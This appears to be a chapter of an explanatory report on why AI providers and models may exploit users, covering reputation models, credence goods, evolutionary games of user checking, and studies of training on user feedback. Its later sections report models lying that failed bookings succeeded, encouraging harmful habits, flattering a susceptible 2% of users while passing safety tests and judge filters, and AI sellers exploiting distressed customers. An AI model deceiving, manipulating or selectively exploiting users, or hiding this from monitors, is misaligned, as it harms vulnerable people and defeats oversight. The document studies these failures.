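A mechanic examines cars that are equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair benefits the motorist, but the wrong one does more harm than the right one does good. This mechanic wants what the motorist wants, but there is a small chance that any given mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Each motorist visits once and sees which repairs earlier customers received, but not what their cars needed.

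Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a motorist, the wrong one is worth −3, and motorists start out thinking 1% of mechanics are crooks. On average, a motorist gains 1 from an honest mechanic and loses 1 with a crook, so motorists stay away once they think a mechanic is at least as likely to be a crook as honest. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a crook always does, so each new engine on a mechanic's record doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. After six in a row, motorists put the probability at 39%. A seventh would raise it to 56%, and motorists would stop coming.

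Now a car comes in that does need a new engine. A mechanic who cares enough about future customers will do a tune-up instead, which harms this motorist but protects the mechanic's reputation. Motorists can predict this, so they already stay away after six engines in a row. A sixth engine would therefore drive customers away, so the mechanic avoids it, and motorists stay away after five. The same reasoning applies to five engines, then four, and so on, until a patient mechanic gains almost nothing from being in business, despite being honest from the start.

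A travel assistant could face the same problem. If users suspect that it pushes expensive tickets, it may stop recommending flexible fares even to people whose plans are likely to change. Training it to look unbiased would make this worse. Ely and colleagues found that the problem persists when customers also learn how the repairs turned out, unless that information is perfectly accurate.

The result depends on customers being free to stay away, because nobody learns anything about an expert who has no customers. It also fails if people think the expert is likely enough to be committed to honest advice. Ely and Välimäki showed that the loss can be avoided when every party has long-run objectives. A user who returns to the same assistant for years therefore has an advantage over the motorists, who each visit once.

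### Products that buyers can't judge afterwards

The repeat-purchase argument assumes that customers eventually learn what they bought. MacLeod's survey of ways to enforce contracts found that how well the mechanism works depends heavily on the kind of good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe the main types, including goods people can inspect before buying, such as clothes, and goods they can judge by using, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. In an example from Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), a mechanic replaces a filter when cleaning it would have been enough. The car runs well either way, so the customer sees no reason to complain.

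Much chatbot advice is a credence good. Someone who buys insurance on a chatbot's recommendation will rarely find out whether a cheaper policy would have been just as good. For such advice, x may be close to zero. If x is 0.1%, with g still 0.5, δ = 0.9 and nobody else leaving, the provider would need an honest margin of about 56 per period, more than 100 times what it gains by exploiting the user, and if x is zero, no margin is large enough.

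Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied what AI experts do when reputation can't restrain them. Each market ran for a single round, so nobody could build a record. Experts set prices, and customers then chose among them. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6.

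When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, played both the experts and the customers, no customer in any simulation approached an expert unless experts were liable for solving the problem. The AI experts charged too much and consistently planned to cheat, though telling them to care about fairness or total welfare reduced the cheating. Markets with human experts and human customers did better than the theory predicts, partly because some experts chose to be honest. AI experts serving human customers earned more than human experts did, and their customers generally earned less.

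Emons (1997) showed in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* that honest markets for credence goods are possible in theory. One way to make experts honest is to remove the gain from lying, g. Suppose customers in Erlei's market can verify which treatment they received, and an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. The expert earns 1 from either, so g is zero and honesty doesn't depend on anyone catching lies. Customers can check that the markups are equal even though they can't check the diagnosis.

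In practice, letting customers verify the treatment didn't make the human markets more efficient. AI experts that had seen data from earlier human markets set prices in line with the theory, which attracted customers, but then gave many of those customers the cheap treatment when they needed the expensive one.

Reputation can still help somewhat. Erlei reports that in the field experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues, online ratings improved outcomes, but customers' attempts to diagnose the problem themselves did not. Openness about an AI's objective also helped in Erlei's own experiments. When human experts could choose their AI's objective and customers could see the choice, many of them chose to maximize the total payoff, and customers preferred these experts to self-interested ones. The gains disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective.

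### Building trust in order to spend it

Some sellers behave well only to make a later betrayal more profitable. Klein and Leffler show that this is a serious problem when everyone knows when a firm will close. In its last period, the firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and customers will refuse to pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, a price premium can still keep it honest for most of its life.

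A seller that stays in business can cheat repeatedly if customers forgive it. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2010) examines formulas that software agents use to decide whom to trust. It studies a "con-man" that cooperates until its trust score reaches a threshold, cheats once and then rebuilds the score. One family of formulas sets the score at (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2), where good and bad are the numbers of honest and dishonest dealings. Suppose users deal with anyone who scores at least 0.8. Three honest dealings bring a newcomer to exactly 0.8. It cheats once and falls to 0.67, and four more honest dealings take it back to 0.8. It can keep cheating in one of every five dealings indefinitely, because its score returns to 0.8 each time.

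Forgiveness weakens the no-exploitation condition in the same way, because the condition assumes that users who leave never return. If they come back after four periods, the provider loses only four periods of profit from them. With δ = 0.9 and k = 0, the required x then rises from 5.6% to about 16%.

Salehi-Abari and White proved that a con-man can exploit several well-known scoring schemes indefinitely. Under their own scheme, AER, a provider needs a greater number of honest dealings to recover from each betrayal than from the one before, with no upper limit, so no fixed cycle of cheating can continue forever. But a scheme based only on results would also count an honest provider's mistakes as betrayals, and the provider would need longer and longer to recover from each one.

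## How user trust and provider conduct evolve together

In the no-exploitation condition, x, the chance that an exploited user finds out and leaves, is a fixed number. But x depends on how often users check, and people tend to check less when a service has treated them well. Good conduct by providers can therefore reduce the checking that made good conduct profitable.

Evolutionary game theory is a way to study this kind of feedback. It assumes that people and companies don't work out the best strategy for themselves but copy others who are doing better. In a common version, a player who earns f looks at a randomly chosen player who earns f′ and copies that player's strategy with probability

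1 / (1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))),

where β sets how strongly earnings influence copying. If β is 0.1, a player copies someone who earns the same half the time and someone who earns 3 more about 57% of the time. Now and then a player also tries a strategy at random. Strategies that earn more become more common, and as they spread they change what every other strategy earns.

### Trust as a way to save on checking

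Han and colleagues used this method to find out when trust is beneficial. In their game, two players play about 50 rounds. In each round, two cooperators earn 1 each and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. A player loses ε in each round they check what their partner did.

Five strategies compete. Some players always cooperate and some always cheat. Tit-for-tat players copy their partner's previous move, and checking that move lowers their payoff by ε in every round. Trusters follow the checking rule described earlier, with a threshold of three and a one-in-four chance of checking after that. Trust exploiters behave well until they have earned a truster's trust and then cheat in every round.

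If the checking cost ε is 0.25, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75 each per round, while two trusters earn about 0.93 each because they check less. In the simulations, trusters were the most common type when ε was below about 0.3, and players who always cheat took over when ε was high.

Whether an exploiter gains from betrayal depends on how often trusters keep checking. Against trusters who check one round in four, an exploiter cheats for about four rounds before being caught and averages only 0.2 per round over the whole relationship. If trusters check one round in fifty, the exploiter averages about 1.27, more than the 0.98 that trusters earn with each other. In the simulations, careless trust allowed exploiters to spread. When checking reduced payoffs only slightly, careless trust even led to less cooperation than having no trust strategies at all. Longer relationships helped trusters,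 because many rounds of cooperation made up for a few rounds of being exploited.

Perret and colleagues added mistakes to the game. Tit-for-tat players retaliate after an accidental defection and their partners retaliate in turn, so one mistake can end cooperation permanently. Trusters overlook mistakes in the rounds they don't check. In the game with the strongest temptation to cheat, trust strategies raised cooperation most when players made mistakes 2–3% of the time. But cooperation in that game fell when trusters checked one round in 25 instead of one in four.

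People seem to behave somewhat like these trusters. Perret and colleagues cite a trust-game experiment by Goeschl and Jarke (2017), in which people checked their partners less when checking cost money and less in later rounds.

### A game between users and providers

In those models, both players have the same options and can exploit each other. Bashir and colleagues gave users and AI providers different roles. A provider offers either a safe or an unsafe system and treats every user the same way. A safe system costs the provider c per round, while a provider with an unsafe system pays a penalty v in each round that someone uses it. The same game can describe exploitation if c stands for the profit a provider gives up by treating users well.

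Users have five strategies:

- **Blind adopters** use the system in every round and never check.
- **Non-adopters** never use it.
- **Tit-for-tat users** adopt in the first round, check every round and stop using the system if it proves unsafe.
- **Trusters** start like tit-for-tat users, but after three safe rounds in a row they check only one round in four.
- **Sceptics** also start like tit-for-tat users, but after three unsafe rounds in a row they stay away and check one round in four to see whether the provider has improved.

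The main simulations run for 10 rounds, with costs c = 0.5 and v = 0.1. Each round of use earns the provider 4 before these costs. The user gains 4 if the system is safe and loses 0.8 if it isn't. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| User strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Safe provider's payoff | Unsafe provider's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
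| Blind adopter | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Non-adopter | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 − ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Truster | 4 − 0.475ε | −0.08 − ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Sceptic | 4 − ε | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | 0.39 |

With blind adopters, an unsafe provider earns 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 per round and a safe one earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The penalty is too small to matter because it reduces earnings less than providing safety does. With users who check, an unsafe provider earns 3.9 in the first round and nothing in the other nine, an average of 0.39 per round, while a safe provider still earns 3.5.

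Not every user needs to check. If a share s of users adopt blindly and the rest check, an unsafe provider averages 3.9s + 0.39(1 − s). This is below 3.5 when s is less than about 89%, so at these values, checking by about 11% of users can keep providers safe for everyone.

### Why vigilance erodes

Checking safe providers brings the user no benefit. Once all providers are safe, a blind adopter earns 4, a truster earns 4 − 0.475ε and a tit-for-tat user earns 4 − ε. Users therefore copy the blind adopters, who earn more and still benefit from the safety that the remaining checkers enforce. When blind adopters exceed 89% of users, unsafe providers start to earn more than safe ones, and other providers copy them.

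Whether vigilance returns, and how quickly, depends on the monitoring cost, ε. A user who checks and leaves after one round loses 0.08 per round to an unsafe provider instead of 0.8, which saves 0.72 before the cost of checking. Trusters do better than blind adopters once about 7% of providers are unsafe if ε is 0.1, but only once about 52% are unsafe if ε is 0.5. If ε is above 0.72, trusters do worse even when every provider is unsafe. Users can still protect themselves by giving up on AI, which is better than blind adoption when fewer than one in six providers is safe.

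The simulations by Bashir and colleagues follow this pattern. They started with equal numbers of each type of user and of safe and unsafe providers. When the cost of checking was low, providers quickly became safe and sceptics became the most common users. At ε = 0.5, the populations cycled: blind adoption spread, providers became unsafe, users started checking again, and providers became safe again. At ε = 1, blind adoption spread first, providers exploited it, and users then abandoned AI. Providers stayed unsafe afterwards because safety costs money even when there are no customers.

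The collapse came at a higher ε when simulated users and providers learned by trial and error from their own payoffs instead of copying others. In the main version, players tried a random strategy 1% of the time. Enough trusters survived at ε = 1 to keep most providers safe, but cooperation collapsed at ε = 2. When players experimented 10% of the time, 56% of providers were still safe at ε = 2. When they learned quickly and rarely experimented, all providers became unsafe at ε = 1. Experimenting helped because it kept some users checking even when checking didn't improve their payoffs. Real users also differ in how much they enjoy or need to check, which might have a similar effect.

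### Three possible long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues found three outcomes that can be stable when all users behave alike and all providers behave alike.

| Outcome | When it is stable |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody adopts, and providers are unsafe | Unsafe systems harm their users |
| Everybody adopts, and providers are unsafe | Unsafe systems still benefit their users, and v is less than c |
| Everybody adopts, and providers are safe | v is greater than c |

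Only the last of these is a cooperative equilibrium. With c = 0.5, a penalty of 0.6 would be enough to sustain it, since an unsafe provider would then earn 3.4 from a blind adopter and a safe provider would earn 3.5. In the model, unsafe providers pay the penalty even if no user checks, so somebody else, such as a regulator, has to detect the unsafe conduct.

A large penalty doesn't rule out the outcome in which nobody adopts AI. A provider without customers pays no penalty, and it saves c, the cost of being safe. If users have given up on AI, raising the penalty doesn't give any single provider a reason to become safe or any single user a reason to come back.

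The paper concludes that the safe outcome requires both a sufficient penalty and easy checking, but by its own inequalities, that outcome is stable whenever v exceeds c. That condition doesn't include ε, and nobody checks once the outcome is reached. Easy checking can help a population get there, and it is the main protection when the penalty is too small. The penalty was too small in the main simulations, where v was 0.1 and c was 0.5. Of the three outcomes, only the one in which nobody adopts was stable, so the cooperation at low ε depended on users who kept checking.

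The paper also suggests that longer relationships make unsafe conduct more attractive unless penalties grow with them. Its own inequality implies the opposite. If b is the provider's income from each round of use and r is the number of rounds, being unsafe pays against users who check only if

b(1 − r) + rc > v.

With b = 4 and c = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 for one round, −3 for two and −31 for ten. A provider that expects at least two rounds therefore does better by being safe, even without a penalty. Its average income per round from cheating a user who checks falls from 3.9 over one round to 1.95 over two and 0.39 over ten. This agrees with the argument about repeat purchases. With blind adopters, an unsafe provider earns 3.9 per round however long the relationship lasts.

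The paper's explanation of the cycles has a similar problem. It links them to a balance between blind adopters and non-adopters, in which the share of blind adopters would be c/v. At the simulated values, that share would be 500%, which is impossible. The cycles more likely centre on the mix of 89% blind adopters and 11% checkers. The paper rules out such a mix, but its calculation is correct only if unsafe systems still benefit users, and in these simulations they harmed users.

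### Paying for information about providers

Users can rely on journalists and reviewers instead of checking for themselves. In May 2024, Google's AI search answers advised someone to add glue to pizza sauce. The story spread on social media and then in the press, and Google adjusted the feature. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a model in which only news coverage restrains providers.

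Users in the model can adopt AI systems blindly, never adopt them, or follow one of two news outlets. One outlet investigates providers, judges them correctly with probability q and passes the cost on to its readers. The other is free, but its verdicts are random. Readers adopt a system only if their outlet calls it safe.

Suppose q is 90% and each adoption earns the provider 0.4. A safe provider wins 90% of the accurate outlet's readers and an unsafe one wins 10%, a difference worth 0.32 per reader. Blind adopters and readers of the free outlet treat both kinds of provider alike, so they give providers no reason to be safe. If safety costs 0.1, at least 31.25% of users must read the accurate outlet for safety to be worthwhile. If safety costs 0.2, the required share rises to 62.5%.

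However, users will pay for the outlet only when the share of unsafe providers is neither too low nor too high. Suppose a safe system is worth 0.4 to a user, an unsafe one does 0.8 of harm, and the accurate outlet costs 0.05. Reading it is better than adopting blindly only while more than about 12% of providers are unsafe, and better than avoiding AI only while at least about 30% are safe. Good journalism therefore reduces demand for itself: once it has made most providers safe, readers stop paying and adopt blindly, unsafe providers return, and the outlet becomes worth reading again.

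Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found these cycles in their simulations, but small differences in the starting mix of strategies could prevent them. In one example, the populations kept cycling when half the providers were safe at first, but collapsed into non-adoption and unsafe systems when only 45% were safe. Of more than a million starting mixes, 38.6% ended in this collapse. The populations could recover from it in a version with a limited number of players who sometimes changed strategy at random.

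The outlets in this model always do their job. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let commentators decide whether to investigate. A commentator pays for an investigation and is rewarded in reputation if the recommendation turns out to be right. One who doesn't investigate has to guess. Investigating pays when

y × w × (gain + loss) > cost,

where y is the share of users who follow recommendations, w is the chance that a guess is wrong, and the gain and loss are the changes in reputation from being right or wrong. If half of all guesses are wrong and the gain and loss are both 1, commentators with a full audience will spend up to 1 on an investigation. With half the audience, they will spend only 0.5. When reputation was worth little to commentators in the simulations, accurate reporting collapsed and more providers became unsafe.

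Users in this second model either follow recommendations or never adopt, so they can't switch to blind adoption, although the first model suggests they would. This matters because if safe providers make users lose interest in recommendations, y falls and, by the inequality, commentators lose their reason to investigate. Funding that doesn't depend on audience size would avoid this problem.

### Checks that miss the truth

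All the models of direct checking assume that a check reveals what the provider did. Han and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote. It is reasonable when a customer counts change in a shop, but less so when a user checks a chatbot's advice, because much of that advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after use.

Suppose users in the game by Bashir and colleagues check every round, but each check catches an unsafe system only 10% of the time. An unsafe provider then keeps a user for about 6.5 of the 10 rounds instead of one and earns 2.54 per round. A safe provider earns 3.5, so providers would still stay safe if every user checked. But the share of users who must check to keep providers safe rises from 11% to 29%, and each user gains less from checking. Before the cost of checking, a tit-for-tat user saves 0.28 per round with an unsafe provider, compared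 with 0.72 if checks are perfect.

The signs that people use to judge a speaker may also become less informative. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026)

 makes this argument about fluency and confidence. As the paper points out, a person who speaks confidently and turns out to be wrong loses credibility, so confidence tells the listener something. A model trained to produce what readers prefer can sound just as confident with nothing at stake.

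Users seem to rely on such signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed participants three times, daily AI use rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. This decline in confidence is modest, and it doesn't show that using AI caused it or that people became worse at checking.

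Checking also takes a lot of time. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a study in which verification took up 22.4% of the session. The design of a service can change how much effort checking takes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that cited sources make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. In the model, sources lower ε, but a persuasive explanation can lead users to check less without making checking any easier.

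### Whether trusting users really check less

In the models, trust means checking less, but people who say they trust a chatbot don't necessarily check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. About 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and 67% said they double-check information before acting on it. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01, practically zero.

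If checking is a habit, vigilance may erode more slowly than the models predict, but the survey is weak evidence for this. It measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may exaggerate how often they check. Most participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation became −0.12, so a small tendency for trusting users to check less remains possible. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't test the models' prediction that the same user will check less after a run of good experiences.

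### Providers that adapt to being watched

Providers in the game by Bashir and colleagues are either always safe or always unsafe. A provider could instead copy the trust exploiters in the earlier models and behave well only for the first three rounds. With the same payoffs, it would earn about 2.4 per round from trusters who check one round in four, less than the 3.5 it would earn by staying safe. If trusters checked only one round in thirty, it would earn 3.52, slightly more than by staying safe. Occasional checks are therefore quite a strong defence against a provider that waits to be trusted before turning unsafe, as long as it can't predict them.

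Real checks are easier to predict than the random ones in the models. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI agents checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time or when they felt confident in the AI. They sometimes didn't notice that they had stopped paying attention. A service that learned these patterns could behave well when a check was likely and cut corners when the user was in a hurry. Checking one round in four would then offer little protection, because the provider would behave well in the rounds that users checked.

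Like the personalizing provider described earlier, a provider that learned which users check could treat only those users well, and the 11% who check would then protect only themselves.

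## How training on user feedback teaches a system to exploit

A service can end up treating careful users well and exploiting others even if nobody at the company wants that. Companies often train chatbots on users' reactions, so the chatbots give more of the kinds of reply that users approve of. If some users approve of replies that harm them, those replies become more common too.

### The training loop

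The simplest version of the loop has four steps:

1. The company deploys a model, and people use it.
2. Users rate some of the replies, for example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. The company retrains the model so that it produces more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the disapproved ones.
4. The company deploys the new model, and the loop starts again.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a few replies will always flatter the user more than the rest. Suppose 1% of replies to a group of users are flattering. The users approve of 95% of flattering replies and 50% of the others, and each retraining makes the model reproduce the mix of replies they approved. Each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 95/50, or 1.9. After eight rounds, 63% of replies are flattering. No step in the process explicitly calls for flattery, and an engineer monitoring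 the numbers would see only that approval had risen from 50% to 78%.

Training on user feedback can teach a model to exploit users even when the no-exploitation condition holds, meaning that exploitation doesn't benefit the company. Users usually rate a reply before they know whether the advice was any good, and the rating doesn't change if they quit three months later. A patient company with a discount factor of 0.9 may therefore train its model as if it were zero.

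With user feedback, the person who reveals a weakness in the conversation also rates the reply, so the model can learn which replies work on which people. When companies pay people to rate replies instead, the model has no information about the rater who will judge a particular reply. User feedback is also free, and satisfied users are good for business.

### What a model learned from simulated users

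Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this loop with users simulated by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. They used another model to generate about 128,000 opening situations.

In each round, the model answered a sample of these situations, and the simulated users rated its messages. The researchers added up the ratings for each conversation and kept those with the highest and lowest totals. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to train the model towards the high-rated conversations and away from the low-rated ones. The standard method needs people to compare two replies to the same question, but KTO can learn from separate good and bad examples, which is what thumbs-up buttons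 provide. The retrained model then answered the next sample.

The experiment had four settings. In each one, a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

| Setting | Why a harmful reply earned approval | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversations | Users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit, sometimes with advice on how to pursue it |
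| Booking help | The booking tool had failed, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it | Say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of making it |
| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge users to go ahead |
| Political questions | Users liked replies that agreed with them | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

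The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The timing of feedback mattered in the booking setting because the model received a good rating before the traveller could get to the airport and discover that it had lied about booking a ticket.

Language models played the users, so the experiment can't measure how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues call the setting with risky choices unrealistic. They also point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

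### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. In a later, more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement of their habits. Background notes described this minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the other users as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Two versions of the same user with different character traits received different replies. The result also held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

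An example shows why training favours this pattern. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest replies 90% of the time and flattering replies 60%, while the susceptible 2% of users approve of honest replies 50% of the time and flattering replies 95%.

| Whom the model flatters | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Overall approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 90% | 50% | 89.2% |
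| Everybody | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 90% | 95% | 90.1% |

Training on approval therefore teaches the system to flatter only the users who respond to flattery with higher approval. The company sees overall approval rise from 89.2% to 90.1%, as it would if every user had become slightly happier. Splitting the figures by type of user might not reveal the problem either, because the exploited users would appear to be the most satisfied.

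Other common checks can miss the targeting. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. Models trained on feedback from susceptible users alone often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change. These tests use general questions, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

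The researchers also took a model trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible and asked it to write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful habit as good for the user. This isn't proof of intent, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But someone checking the reasoning for bad motives would mostly have found stated concern for the user.

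*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model repeat false information to other people. So even if simulated users aren't typical of real ones, the 2% result requires only that a few real users reward replies that harm them, and that something in the conversation identifies those users.

### Two safeguards that sometimes backfired

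Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. But the model's scores on the standard safety tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

They then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model learned a different deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A traveller eventually discovers a missing ticket but may never learn that the assistant had tried to book one and failed. The filter therefore lowered x,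 the chance in the no-exploitation condition that an exploited user finds out and leaves.

The filter backfired because it removed only the harm that the judge detected. The best-rated of the remaining conversations still tended to manipulate the user, but more subtly. In the therapy and political settings, the judge flagged most of the openly harmful replies, yet the model learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline examples that passed. The researchers also tried a more detailed set of principles for the judge, a five-point scale of harm, and training the model away from the rejected replies. None of these worked best in every setting, and all of them left user approval as the goal of training.

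### Feedback from real users

Williams and colleagues didn't train their models on feedback from real users, partly because of the cost and the ethical problems. In 2025, OpenAI released a model trained partly on such feedback and withdrew it within days (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The scores combined several signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

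OpenAI's tests before launch looked good. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results. The A/B test couldn't easily have exposed the problem because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users' ratings favour flattery, both the training and the test will favour it.

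OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

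This is good evidence that user approval can push a widely used model towards sycophancy, but it does not show how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Its account also does not describe the model targeting particular users. The flattery was general enough for the company to recognize within days, whereas flattery aimed at 2% of users could have lasted much longer.

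*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual process across 15 versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, and after each release it used new conversations to train the next version. It measured how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in amount of use.

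Most of the training signal came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Meta also built models to predict which replies users would give a thumbs-up, but judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended to rate a final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful questions. Meta therefore used the predictions only to help choose training examples, which weakens the pressure towards flattery but doesn't remove it.

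Even the annotators' preferences became an unreliable target when Meta optimised for them too hard. A model trained to predict preferences scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations. But engagement among people who used the characters was 2.9% lower by Meta's measure, and the share of people using them hardly changed.

That measure tracks activity, not money. Meta now treats a preference score above 65% as a warning sign, which protects the company from replies that score well but don't engage people. Replies that engage users by exploiting their loneliness would raise the engagement figures as well, so the limit doesn't protect users from them.

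### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

A company can also train a model on people's choices instead of their ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, and were told to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

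The table gives the results of the second method. The win rate is how often simulated people preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the messages in the other two tasks for disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
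| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so gaining popularity doesn't always require deception.

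The link between success and deception is weakest in sales. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For Qwen, the same method raised misrepresentation by 57%, from nine to about 15 misleading pitches per 1,024 products, with almost no gain in sales. Deception sometimes increased during training without clearly being the reason customers bought.

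El and Zou tested a trained Llama model's product descriptions on real people, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This supports using simulated audiences to measure a pitch's appeal. It doesn't show that real customers would reward deception, because the participants never received a product. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the original description didn't mention the material. A buyer who opened the package and saw that the claim was false could leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims this way.

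The results also depend on how the researchers simulate the audience. When they replaced the life stories with basic facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, and populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly. The experiments support the claim that training for an audience's approval can increase deception, but they don't reliably show how much deception would increase with real customers or voters.

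### Newer and more capable models

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of their main model. All these models are now old and far less capable than the leading ones. Researchers studying newer models haven't repeated the 2% experiment with real users, but they have tested two of the abilities involved: using a person's weakness to influence them, and adjusting behaviour to whatever earns a high score.

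The hidden-goal experiments by Jiang and colleagues tested the first ability without any training on feedback. They paired each simulated customer who mentioned a problem with one who said the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. With an explicit sales goal, nine openly downloadable models exploited customers in financial trouble 10.4 percentage points more than their counterparts, after adjusting for the models' behavior with no goal. For emotional distress, the difference was 6.7 points. But the models exploited customers who knew little about the product slightly less than knowledgeable ones, and having nobody to ask for advice made no difference. Models can therefore already exploit some weaknesses when a business gives them a sales goal.

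GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the sales goal, which shows that a capable model can resist such instructions. This result doesn't show how it would behave after many rounds of training on sales or approval. The model in the 2024 experiments also behaved well before its training began.

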